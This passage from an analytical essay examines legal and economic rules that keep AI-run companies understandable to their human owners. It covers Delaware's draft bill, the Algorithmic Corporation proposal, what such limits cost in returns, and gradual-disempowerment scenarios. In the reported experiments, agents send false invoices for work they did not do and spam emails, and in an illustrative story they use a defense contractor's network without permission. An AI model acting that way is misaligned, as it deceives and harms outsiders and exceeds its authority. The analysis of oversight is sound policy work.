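The draft is strongest on exit planning. Section 8005(c)(6) requires each applicant to explain how it would wind down after completing the test on schedule, leaving early, or being expelled by the state. The plan for expulsion must include emergency measures to stop the agent. Applicants must also swear that they can terminate the agent and must list any commercial obligations they expect to outlast the test.

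An AIC can't lawfully operate without an owner either. It dissolves when it has no member, which happens if an individual owner dies or a company that owns it dissolves or goes bankrupt. The last owner's legal representative may then wind it up. This is better than the ownerless agents that Hu and Fangting imagined, but someone still has to be able to switch the agent off.

The draft does not limit the time or cost of getting the owner's money back. A member may dissolve an AIC at any time, but the AIC may keep operating for as long as is reasonable to get the best value for its assets. The $50,000 cash minimum may not help much, because in an AIC with $10 million of property and debts it is half a percent of assets, far less than the trust's proposed schedule requires within 30 days.

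Claims may also continue long after the sale. The AIC can write to people it knows it owes and give them at least 120 days to claim, but this procedure doesn't cover contingent debts. For those, the AIC can publish a notice that bars claims made more than three years after publication, but it doesn't have to.

Suppose an AIC has guaranteed a partner's $5 million loan. It sells everything, publishes the notice and pays its owner the remaining $600,000. Two years later, the partner defaults. The lender could claim up to $600,000 from the owner, so the owner could not safely have spent the money. To avoid this, the AIC could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in company disputes, to decide how much to set aside for such claims. Once the AIC had set that amount aside, the lender could not claim the rest from the owner.

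The owner must keep records for only two years after leaving the trial, so it could lawfully destroy the evidence while the lender still had time to sue. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. An AIC that published its notice just before the act expired would face claims for almost three more years, and the draft doesn't specify which rules would apply to those claims.

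### The Algorithmic Corporation

Arbel and colleagues designed the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, for a different problem. In their opening story, set in 2030, someone lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the agents have been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which one authorized this or whom it was working for.

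The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which links an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals so that a penalty affects the system that caused the harm. It argues that thin identity alone is not enough because owners often can't predict or monitor what their agents do.

An A-corp would be a company with human owners and AI managers. A public registry would record who owns it, and a change of owner would take effect only once recorded there. The owner would give the AI manager a private key, a secret code for signing the company's actions. The manager could give other AI systems tokens granting narrower powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. A supplier could check a signature against the registry in a fraction of a second, and an investigator could trace any signed action back through the tokens to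 the A-corp and its owner.

Thick identity is supposed to develop without anyone designing it. An AI manager needs the A-corp's money to achieve its goals, so it has a reason to share control only with systems that have similar goals. Managers that choose badly lose the money, and their A-corps fail. Arbel and colleagues stress that humans do not need to know the systems' preferences, or even how many systems an A-corp contains.

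That helps a court but doesn't solve the trustees' problem. If one of the trust's 140 entities injured a tenant, a court could quickly find out from the registry which A-corp was responsible and who owned it. But the trustees couldn't use the registry to find out which loans would fall due after they sold the shipping business. They could remain as confused as before even if all 140 entities had valid certificates and a complete trail of signatures. The paper's conclusion states the goal of making AI agents legible to the state, which is the kind of legibility Scott wrote about.

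One suggestion is that an A-corp could pay the AI systems that work for it by letting them spend some of its resources on their own goals. This could make matters worse for owners, because the trust's ledger would include spending that the trustees had not instructed, and they might not be able to tell it from theft or error.

Arbel and colleagues consider whether AI agents might create too many A-corps. They expect that registration fees, capital requirements and the inconvenience of running many companies will prevent this, and they point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries. But obstacles that prevent millions of companies could still allow far more than twelve, as they have at large banks.

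The system of keys would still help the trust enforce its own rule. The registry could show that the agent has no power to sign guarantees. A lender's software would then automatically reject any guarantee the agent signed, so the trustees would no longer need to warn every lender. A registry could also refuse to register a thirteenth company. However, an A-corp could not escape a properly signed contract by arguing that one of its AI systems had exceeded its role. The trustees should therefore keep the unrestricted key, although the proposal would normally give it to the AI manager.

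### The argument over liability

Most of the public debate about Delaware's bill concerns who would pay if an AI-run company caused harm. According to Fasken, supporters think AI-driven commerce is coming anyway and needs its own company law. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, said in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* that the state would be irresponsible to ignore the subject, since so many companies already form there. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, said the aim was to define who is liable, and denied trying to shield anyone from liability.

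Critics doubt that the AIC is needed and object to its liability shield. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem". Quinn's example of Luna somewhat supports this view, since this AI agent already manages stock and prices and hires staff at a San Francisco shop without an AIC. Another law professor, Andrew Baker, expected an "overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. State Representative Frank Burns thinks the shield would encourage owners to use riskier models, and suspects that the state mainly wants the revenue.

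On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for all documents on the state's proposal for AI-run companies by 9 November (Delaware Public Media, *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026). WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency on AI-run companies* quotes his concern that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. Meyer questioned the letter's timing, just before an election. The Democrats then won the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so Comer will probably lose the chair in January. The new majority has promised its own investigations of AI companies.

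The liability shield may be weaker than its critics fear, because two parts of the draft seem to conflict. Under section 81-303, the member is not liable for the AIC's debts merely because it is the member. But section 81-402 requires the member to add whatever money is needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and section 81-403 lets creditors enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC with $300,000 of assets and a $50,000 capital minimum loses a lawsuit for $1 million. It would need more than $1.05 million of assets to meet the standard again, so on a literal reading the member would owe more than $750,000. A court might well reject this reading, since it would leave little of the limited liability that section 81-303 provides.

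How much an owner can lose affects legibility as well as compensation. An owner who must cover every shortfall has a strong reason to pay an accountant to look for forgotten guarantees. If the owner can lose only a small initial investment, they may tolerate a confusing company, and tenants or suppliers would bear more of the losses that confusion causes.

### The smallest useful amendments

If the bill passed as written, the committee could adopt many of the missing rules without another vote, because the draft lets it add entry requirements, attach conditions to approvals and demand periodic reports. But a later committee could remove them just as easily, and the draft exempts the committee's rules from the state's usual procedures and from ordinary court review. So the main limits belong in the statute, and the committee can set details such as the ledger's format.

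Adding the comprehension test would also take only a small change to the draft, which already has a member representative, an individual who acts for the owner. Section 8006(e) could require that person to answer an independent examiner's prediction questions about the planned holdings before approval, and about the actual holdings every year. The committee could also publish the scores with the number of entities and layers in each group, without naming the owners, to provide some of the missing evidence on how much structure people can follow.

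The table compares both proposals with the four parts of the requirement. With suitable wording, each amendment would work for either one.

| Part | Delaware's draft | Algorithmic Corporation | Smallest amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity limit | One owner per AIC, but no limit on how many AICs or subsidiaries an owner can have | No limit, only registration and capital costs | Cap the total number of entities under each owner, including ordinary subsidiaries, at a number on which the owner's representative has passed the test |
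| Nesting depth | An AIC may not directly own another AIC, but an LLC between them may avoid the ban | Identifiable human owners, but no limit on layers below the A-corp | Ban indirect ownership of one AI-run company by another, and limit layers of ordinary subsidiaries |
| Standardized ledger | A signed record of every action, which the owner may read, but no fixed format | A signed trail of who authorized each action, but no required accounts | Require monthly accounts in one format, covering subsidiaries and guarantees, and have an accountant check them against outside records |
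| Unwinding on demand | Wind-down plans, a way to stop the agent and minimum cash, but no limit on the time or cost of repaying the owner | The owner can withdraw the assets and close the company, but no deadline or cost limit applies | Set a maximum time and cost for returning the owner's money, require cash for remaining claims, and rehearse part of the exit each year |

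## Estimating the returns given up

Caps on the number of entities and deadlines for returning money can lower an owner's returns, whether a statute or the trustees impose them. The legibility cost is the return that the trust gives up because its agent must use only structures the trustees can understand. It has five sources, which the trustees should estimate separately because they can reduce some without weakening the rule.

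### Five sources of cost

| Source | Example | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer independent opportunities | The agent turns down a business because all twelve places are full | Compare expected profits with and without the limit |
| Exclusion from illiquid assets | The agent can't join a fund that keeps its investors' money for five years | Multiply the money kept out by the extra return it would have earned |
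| Lost tax and liability advantages | Two buildings have to share a company | Price the extra tax and insurance |
| Slower action | A seller accepts another offer while the trustees read the proposal | Record lost deals and delayed profits |
| Record-keeping | The accountant checks the ledger and rehearses exits | Add up the fees that the trust would not otherwise pay |

The first two can be the largest, but the others are easier to calculate. If the trust puts ten rental buildings into five companies instead of ten, it loses some asset partitioning, so it could lose a second building in a lawsuit over the first. Suppose each building has a 0.5% chance a year of a claim that large, and the trust has $500,000 of its own money in each. The expected extra loss is 10 × 0.5% × $500,000, or $25,000 a year. Running five fewer companies might save $10,000 a year in fees, which leaves a net cost of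 $15,000. Extra liability insurance may well be cheaper.

A lost tax advantage costs the trust money but doesn't make the country poorer, because the government collects what the trust would have saved. The trustees should therefore count the loss as a cost of the rule, though a legislator deciding whether to impose the rule on everyone probably should not.

Delay costs little if the opportunity is still there afterward. Waiting 30 days to buy a business that earns $100,000 a year costs about $8,200. If someone else buys the business first, the trust loses all of its profit, less whatever the agent can earn by using the money elsewhere. The gap between the trust and its rivals compounds if they don't have to wait.

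Record-keeping takes a larger share of a small owner's assets. An accountant who works 40 hours a month at $150 an hour costs $72,000 a year, which is 0.7% of a $10 million trust but 14% of a $500,000 one. An owner with $500,000 would do better to limit the agent to a single company and check that company's bank account herself.

These costs can overlap. If the agent can't buy a building because it would take too long to sell, the trust gives up both an opportunity and an illiquid asset, but the trustees should count the lost profit only once.

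### The formula for constrained portfolios

Fund managers have a formula for the first source of cost. Institutional Investor's *The cost of constraint* recounts that the researcher Richard Grinold published an equation in 1989 for measuring how well a manager predicts share returns. Clarke, de Silva and Thorley (2002), in *Portfolio Constraints and the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, extended his approach to managers whose rules stop them from fully using their forecasts. The extended version is:

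Information ratio = transfer coefficient × skill × √(number of independent bets)

- The **information ratio** is the expected excess return divided by the active risk. The excess return is what a portfolio earns above a benchmark, such as a share index. Active risk is the standard deviation of that excess, a measure of how much it varies from year to year.
- **Skill** is the correlation between the manager's forecasts and what happens. It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for guesses. On even-money bets with two outcomes, a skill of 0.05 means being right 52.5% of the time.
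- The **number of independent bets**, or breadth, is how many separate investment decisions the manager makes in a year.
- The **transfer coefficient** measures how much of the forecasts reaches the portfolio. According to AnalystPrep's *Building Blocks of Active Equity Portfolio Construction*, it runs from 0 for total constraint to 1 for complete freedom.

The square root is there because luck partly cancels out over many bets, while skill adds up. Someone who places 400 bets of $1, with a 52.5% chance of winning each, expects 210 wins and 190 losses, a gain of $20. Luck typically moves the total by √400, or $20, in either direction, so the ratio of expected gain to luck is 1. With 100 bets, the expected gain is $5 and luck typically moves the total by $10, so the ratio is 0.5.

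Suppose the trust's agent has a skill of 0.05 and would make 400 independent bets a year without the rule. Its information ratio would be 1 × 0.05 × √400, or 1.0. Under the rule it makes 100 bets with a transfer coefficient of 0.8, so the ratio is 0.8 × 0.05 × √100, or 0.4. If the trustees accept 5% active risk in both cases, the expected excess return falls from 5% to 2%. The rule costs 3% of $10 million, or $300,000 a year.

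All of these inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Change to the example | Excess return without the rule | Excess return with the rule | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 2.0% | $300,000 |
| The transfer coefficient stays at 1 | 5.0% | 2.5% | $250,000 |
| The agent can still make 400 bets | 5.0% | 4.0% | $100,000 |
| Skill is 0.02 | 2.0% | 0.8% | $120,000 |
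| Skill is zero | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| Every two bets have a correlation of 0.01 | 2.2% | 1.4% | $82,000 |

Skill matters most, because an agent that can't forecast loses nothing by making fewer bets. Independence is nearly as important. A technical appendix from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, defines breadth in a way that discounts bets that tend to win or lose together. If every pair of *n* bets has correlation *ρ*, they count as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent bets. At a correlation of just 0.01, 400 bets count as about 80 and 100 bets as about 50, so a rule that forbids three-quarters of the 400 bets would remove less than 40% of the independent ones. Real holdings are often much more correlated, as when ten buildings in one town all depend on the same employer for tenants.

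The fall from 400 bets to 100 is also doubtful. The trust's rule doesn't count small stakes in listed companies, so a single entity could own shares in 400 of them. The limits would mainly reduce the agent's bets on property and private businesses.

The trustees can't expect to correct a bad estimate soon using the trust's own results. With an expected excess return of 2% and active risk of 5%, the average result would take 25 years to reach two standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for ruling out luck.

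### What illiquid assets pay

Hedge funds, which are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people, give some evidence on what investors earn by giving up quick access to their money. Many have a lockup, a period during which a new investor cannot withdraw. *Share restrictions and asset pricing* (Aragon, 2007) found that funds with lockups earned about 4–7% a year more than funds without them. After Aragon allowed for lockups and other restrictions, the average fund's alpha, the return that its risks don't explain, was negative or statistically insignificant. The restrictions therefore seemed to explain much of what might have looked like skill.

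The trustees' original draft, which required 90% of the trust's value in cash within 30 days, would have let the trust put only $1 million into such funds. If the agent wanted to invest $4 million in them, keeping the other $3 million out would cost $120,000 to $210,000 a year at Aragon's figures. The trustees could instead adopt the looser schedule, which lets 40% of the trust's value take longer than six months to turn into cash, provided that most of it arrives within 18 months. A fund with a one-year lockup would fit that schedule if it paid promptly afterward, so changing the deadline could save the entire amount.

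Other work suggests a smaller premium. A dissertation, *Three Essays on Investments*, found that nearly one in five hedge funds changed their restrictions between 2007 and 2012, and that such changes could explain 18% of Aragon's premium, which would leave about 3.3–5.7%. *The Premium for Hedge Fund Lockups* (2006) modeled the premium an investor should demand for being unable to move money from a bad fund to a good one. It estimated about 1% for a two-year lockup compared with a one-year lockup, rising toward about 3% a year for much longer ones.

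Researchers also disagree about what the premium compensates investors for. Aragon calls it a share illiquidity premium, which suggests a reward for holding assets that are slow to sell. In the model of *Hedge funds signaling and optimal lockup*, investors demand it because they might be stuck with an unskilled manager. If the manager turns out to be good, new investors arrive and dilute the early investors' stake, so the lockup binds only when the manager is bad. The trustees have a very similar fear. If the model is right, a trust that avoids lockups gives up the premium but also avoids the losses that the premium compensates for, so avoiding lockups costs it less than the 4–7% suggests.

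None of these figures comes from rental buildings or small private companies, so the trust should treat them as a rough guide.

### Evidence that simple holdings do well

Complicated methods of dividing money among investments often do no better than simply putting an equal share into each. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested 14 models on seven sets of data. None did consistently better than equal shares on return for the risk taken or on the amount of trading. The models need estimates of how each investment will perform and how it will move with the others, and errors in those estimates more than canceled the gains from optimizing.

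Using figures typical of American stocks, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the models would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to make estimates good enough to beat equal shares with 25 investments, and 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison and found that equal shares are still hard to beat. Li disagrees, and reports a new strategy that significantly outperformed equal shares on data not used to develop it.

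Even if Li's strategy keeps working, an agent could follow it from one brokerage account, because it only changes how much money goes into each investment. The research is therefore good evidence that the trust can keep its holdings simple without giving up much return on listed shares. It doesn't measure the profit lost by not buying a private business, because every method compared chose from the same investments.

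Research on the price of complicated companies is harder to use. Philip Berger and Eli Ofek estimated in 1995 that American companies with several lines of business were worth 13–15% less, on average, than those businesses would have been worth separately. But José Manuel Campa and Simi Kedia argued in 2002 that companies often branch out because their original business is already struggling. When they allowed for this, the discount shrank and sometimes became a premium. Belén Villalonga also found a premium in 2004, using more detailed data on what each company did. Closing companies may therefore not make the trust more valuable. These economists also counted lines of business instead of entities.

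### Live tests of AI agents

Tests of AI agents with real money in 2025 and 2026 don't show that complex structures earn more, but in most of these tests the agents had no chance to build any.

In Alpha Arena, the startup Nof1 gave each of eight AI models $10,000 to trade American technology shares in each of four two-week contests, according to a Bloomberg report in ThinkAdvisor (2026). Together the models lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profits. Four of those six belonged to Grok 4.20, which gained 12% on average, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. In its best contest Grok made 158 trades, while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions. But a version of Qwen had won the previous season, so one victory is weak evidence of ability. Two of the six models made money that season, according to ForkLog's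 *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. ThinkAdvisor adds that at least one model made money in each of 11 such contests, but the median model made money in only two.

Other tests were more favorable. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), some agents beat a buy-and-hold strategy during live trading, though none was consistently ahead. One of these agents combined sixteen specialized sub-agents that reported to two managing agents. It gained almost 40% on the cryptocurrency ether in one version but lost money on bitcoin. Its complexity was also in how it made decisions, while an owner would have needed to understand only a few ordinary positions.

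*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models for 50 days. Each model could only choose what percentage of its money to put into cash, 15 widely traded shares and funds, or ten prediction markets. Models that ranked highly on a popular test of general ability did not necessarily trade better.

Backtests, which replay past markets, can give better evidence about skill because researchers can repeat them. *StockBench* (2025) found that most models beat buying and holding, which returned 0.4% over four months, though several of the better models earned only a little over 2%. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six models 91 times over three periods, including a crash and a long decline. General movements in the market and in types of shares accounted for 78% of the typical run's return. No run had an alpha significantly different from zero, and the average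 alpha was −2.3% a year. A single run could easily miss real skill, since its alpha had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points. The average over all the runs is more reliable, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) separated returns in a similar way for Chinese shares over just over two years. The agents' choice of shares contributed between −77.8% and +0.2%, and only one agent avoided a loss from it. If the trust's agent resembles these, its skill at picking shares is close to zero, and the $300,000 estimate is much too high for that part of its work.

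Better agents may already exist or may arrive soon. Wang tested small and mid-size models, not the strongest available. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, pointed out that people with a profitable AI trading strategy would keep quiet about it, so published tests may miss the best agents.

Agents that ran businesses have mostly lost money too. In December 2026 Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* listed 15 businesses that AI models had devised and run. All 15 lost money, $2,742 in total, and together they made 12 sales. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business started with $1,000 and could create sub-agents. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, and sold nothing. Luna, the San Francisco shop's AI manager, had lost $62,000 of its $100,000 after four months, according to Entrepreneur's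 *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. New businesses often lose money at first, and the shop's rent alone is $7,500 a month, so these results are weak evidence of how a ten-year investment would perform.

Anthropic's vending business is the main exception. It lost money in its first phase but had few losing weeks in its second. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* credits the improvement to stronger models, new locations and more elaborate software, though people could still manipulate the agent. As with the sixteen sub-agents, the extra complexity was in how the agent worked.

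A direct test would give several copies of one agent equal amounts of money, limit half of them to a few entities, and let the rest build any structure they chose. The test would have to run for years, because many of the costs of a tangled structure appear only when someone tries to leave it.

### The break-even calculation

Even with an uncertain cost, the trustees can work out how much protection would justify it:

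Required fall in the loss's yearly probability = annual cost of the rule ÷ size of the loss

If the rule costs $300,000 a year and guards against a loss of $8 million, then to break even it must lower the yearly probability of that loss by 300,000 ÷ 8,000,000, or 3.75 percentage points. A fall from 5% to 1.25% would be just enough. Over ten years, that would reduce the chance of at least one such loss from 40% to 12%. If the yearly probability were only 3% without the rule, the rule could not pay for itself by this measure even if it eliminated the risk.

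With the slightly correlated bets in the earlier table, the cost is $82,000 and the required fall is only one percentage point. Adding the accountant's $72,000 fee to the original $300,000 cost raises the required fall to 4.65 points. The trustees should therefore put more effort into finding out whether the agent can forecast than into negotiating the accountant's fee.

The rule may also make the loss smaller, because trustees who can get out quickly may save part of the money. Suppose the trust faces a 4% yearly chance of losing $8 million without the rule, and a 2% chance of losing $4 million with it. The expected loss falls from $320,000 a year to $80,000, a saving of $240,000. Counting only the drop in probability would give a saving of $160,000.

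Nobody has measured how much a legibility requirement changes these probabilities, and one trust's history isn't enough to estimate it. A trust with a 5% yearly risk has a 60% chance of getting through ten years unharmed, and one with a 1.25% yearly risk has an 88% chance, so either trust would probably avoid harm. To detect the difference reliably, researchers would need to follow more than 30 trusts of each kind for ten years.

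### Ruin and harm to outsiders

For a family with one trust, a 3.75% chance of losing $8 million is much worse than a guaranteed cost of $300,000, though the break-even calculation treats them as equal. The trust can recover $300,000 with a gain of about 3%, but after losing $8 million it would need a gain of 400% on the remaining $2 million.

Comparing growth rates takes account of this. Returns multiply from year to year, so the change in the natural logarithm of the trust's wealth measures their effect on long-run growth. Earning 2% instead of 5% lowers that logarithm by ln 1.05 − ln 1.02, or 0.029. Losing 80% of the trust lowers it by 1.61. By this measure, the rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly probability of that loss by 0.029 ÷ 1.61, or 1.8 percentage points, about half the earlier figure. For a 99% loss, the break-even cut is 3.0 points using the simple average but only 0.6 using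 growth rates. If the trust could lose everything, any reduction in the risk, however small, would justify the rule under the growth calculation. Few families would go that far, but most would probably give up more in returns to avoid ruin than the simple average would justify.

An investor with small stakes in a thousand such trusts could rely more on the average, but only if the trusts failed at different times. If they all used the same agent, a fault in it could ruin many of them in the same year.

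The trustees' calculation also omits what other people lose. If the failure that costs the trust $8 million costs its tenants, suppliers and lenders another $12 million, the simple break-even falls to 300,000 ÷ 20,000,000, or 1.5 points. A rule that cut the probability by two points would save the trust only $160,000 a year, so trustees who considered only the trust's money would reject it. But it would save everyone together $400,000 a year, more than the $300,000 it costs. This is the best economic argument for putting the limits in law, or for making owners cover more of the damage their companies do.

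*7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), an experiment by the AI testing company Bottleneck Labs, suggests how different the two calculations can be. The company gave seven agents a computer and $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing and cost the company nearly $3,200. One agent, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers $12,431, nearly four times the company's costs, for work it had not done. The agents also sent 2,797 spam emails.

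Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, so the figure measures attempted harm. Limits on entities and layers would not have stopped these agents, because they had hardly any of either. A ledger that required evidence of the work behind every invoice could have exposed the false ones, and could have blocked them if the billing software were set to send only invoices with that evidence.

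## Keeping the requirement when competitors drop theirs

Even if the rule does the family trust more good than harm, rivals without such a rule may grow faster. If the family then drops the rule to keep up, and enough other owners do the same, a large part of the economy could end up in structures that no owner can understand.

### How a small gap compounds

Suppose two trusts each start with $10 million. One lets its agent build anything and earns 10% a year. The other keeps the legibility requirement and earns 7%. The three-point gap matches the invented estimate of the rule's cost.

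| Years | Unrestricted trust | Legible trust | Ratio | Legible trust's share of their combined money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $25.9 million | $19.7 million | 1.3 | 43% |
| 20 | $67.3 million | $38.7 million | 1.7 | 37% |
| 30 | $174.5 million | $76.1 million | 2.3 | 30% |

The legible trust still has more than seven times what it started with, so the family may not care. But the larger trust can outbid it for buildings, and sellers may start offering the larger trust their best deals first. Other families see the results and move their money to unrestricted agents. The owners who keep the rule then hold a shrinking share of the economy and probably have less say in its laws.

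Owners switching to unrestricted agents can matter much more than those agents' faster growth. Suppose 90 of 100 equal trusts keep the rule and the other 10 grow faster. If nobody switches, the share of all the money that is under the rule falls from 90% to 80% over 30 years. If owners also move 5% of the money under the rule to unrestricted agents each year, the share falls to about 12%.

### What would break the projection

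The size of the gap is the least certain part of the calculation. With slightly correlated bets, the rule cost the trust only $82,000 a year, or 0.8 percentage points. At that rate, the unrestricted trust would be 1.25 times as large after 30 years.

Losses could reverse the result. After 30 years, a single loss of 56% would wipe out the unrestricted trust's lead. If that trust had a 5% chance each year of losing 80%, its average annual growth would be 1.1 × 0.96 − 1, or 5.6%, which is below the legible trust's 7%. But about 21% of such trusts would go 30 years without such a loss, and each would have $174.5 million. Families tend to compare themselves with the rivals they can still see, so they may feel pressure to drop the rule even when dropping it lowers average growth.

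Taxes narrow the gap but don't close it. A 25% tax on each year's gains would cut the two returns to 7.5% and 5.25%, which would lower the ratio after 30 years from 2.3 to 1.9.

Diminishing returns would eventually stop the ratio from growing. Suppose good private deals are limited, so complex structures earn the extra three points only on the first $20 million and the rest earns 7%. The unrestricted trust would then be 1.6 times as large after 30 years, and never more than about 1.75 times as large.

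### Copying a rival's strategy

One reason for optimism is that people can copy strategies that work. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers a contest between people and AI systems that don't share their aims. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to gain influence over the future, a group of people with similar resources could use a matching one and gain about as much. If so, people with well-behaved AI can roughly keep their initial share of influence.

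The name comes from a proof in game theory about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then follow it too. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

A legibility requirement deliberately gives up some of this copying. If a rival profits from 140 entities, the trust's agent could build 140 too, but the rule forbids it. Critics of the assumption have argued more generally that an AI system that defers to its user's wishes will also defer to her mistakes, and that she can't copy a strategy too subtle for her to understand.

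The trustees could tell their agent to make money and keep them in control of it, and let the agent work out how. They wouldn't need to understand the strategy, but they would be relying on the agent to judge whether they were still in control. The trust can copy any strategy that fits within twelve entities. If a strategy needs more, the trust has to accept a lower return or find an advantage that its rivals lack.

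### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which competition removes human control without anyone planning it. Companies adopt software that advises managers, and then software that replaces them. Those that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, in a network Critch calls the Production Web, and they sell people plenty of cheap goods. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them, and the companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive.

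Critch tells several versions of the story. Companies automate management first in one and engineering first in another. In a third, governments demand regular reports, similar to the trust's ledger, on what the companies spend and why. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Competitive pressure leads to the same outcome in every version. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, who will get there even if one of them wanders off for a while or someone else takes the lead.

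If Critch is right, making one agent legible won't change the outcome much. The remedy would have to reduce the pressure on all the companies.

In the comments on the post, a reader who admired it doubted its assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. They argued that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may object to automation. Another reader thought that the worst dangers come from AI systems with their own aims and that the story distracted from them. The first objection matters more here because if inefficient companies can last for decades, so can a trust that earns 7%.

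### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. About 60% of American national income has gone to labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems do the work, less money reaches workers and businesses have less reason to serve them. They argue that companies that keep strict human oversight would be at a serious disadvantage, and that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced".

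They also describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but direct a falling share of the economy. After 30 years, the legible trust is in a similar position on a small scale. It has $76 million, but that is only 30% of the two trusts' combined money.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, which can slow or reverse a trend. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. The expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. By this reasoning, one public disaster at an unrestricted company might do more for legibility requirements than years of argument. That is plausible,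 but Jedlička uses history mainly to suggest possibilities and does not estimate how strong the resistance would be or whether it would come in time.

Other critics doubt that everyone would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, but questions whether the people who run governments and leading AI companies would lose control of AI systems that obey them. Power would then be concentrated in a few hands, though the difference between that and everyone losing power may not matter much to most families.

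In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter objected that companies mostly act in shareholders' interests, even though the commenter had little idea what the companies they held shares in were doing and suspected that many chief executives don't fully understand their own companies. But this depends on outside checks and an easy exit, which the trust mostly lacks. People can also remain owners after losing control, much as British governments act in the king's name though he doesn't choose their policies.

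Some of these problems would shrink if each person had a loyal AI representative. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* expects them to help but argues that people will also need institutions designed to protect individual agency. The trust faces the same limit because its own loyal agent can't stop other trusts from dropping the rule.

Delay may also make a rule harder to adopt. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarizes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which people delegate to AI because it is more efficient than they are, lose their own abilities through lack of practice, and so become less able to resist delegating more. Trustees who had not followed their holdings for ten years might similarly fail a test they could once have passed.

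Arbel and colleagues considered whether their Algorithmic Corporations would speed up this process by accumulating wealth. They answered that the safeguards against losing political power are political, since people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection is weaker than it looks, because rich companies can influence laws and public opinion. Competition between governments weakens it further.

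### When states compete for companies

An American company can register in a state where it does no business, and that state's law then governs its internal affairs, such as shareholders' rights. States earn fees and taxes from registrations, so they have a reason to offer law that companies like. Scholars call this charter competition, after the charter, the document that creates a company.

William Cary, a former chair of the SEC, argued in 1974 that states' competition for company registrations was a race to the bottom. Managers usually decide where a company registers, so states attract companies by giving managers more freedom at shareholders' expense. Cary wanted minimum federal standards. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company under bad law. The company would then find it harder to raise money and might become a takeover target, so managers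 had a reason to choose good law. Roberta Romano later called the competition the "genius of American corporate law". *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) reports that her side of the debate has become dominant among legal scholars.

Winter's argument depends on investors who can see what a law will cost them and price shares accordingly. A family trust has no share price for its trustees to take as a warning. Tenants and suppliers don't set a company's share price either, although they may bear some of the losses when nobody understands the company.

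LoPucki similarly argues that company law affects outsiders, because it determines who can control a company and what governments can find out about it. Scholars have tended to treat it as a matter between a company and its shareholders and managers, who all chose to take part. Companies can choose their regulators and would mostly prefer none, so LoPucki expects a race to "no meaningful regulation at all". If one state limited algorithms' control of companies, the companies could quickly move elsewhere.

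LoPucki was writing about companies with no human controller, which he expected to be most successful in crime. An obedient agent whose owners don't understand its holdings is a different problem, but the argument about moving to another jurisdiction still applies. If Delaware added an entity limit to its draft bill, an owner who disliked it could form ordinary companies in another state.

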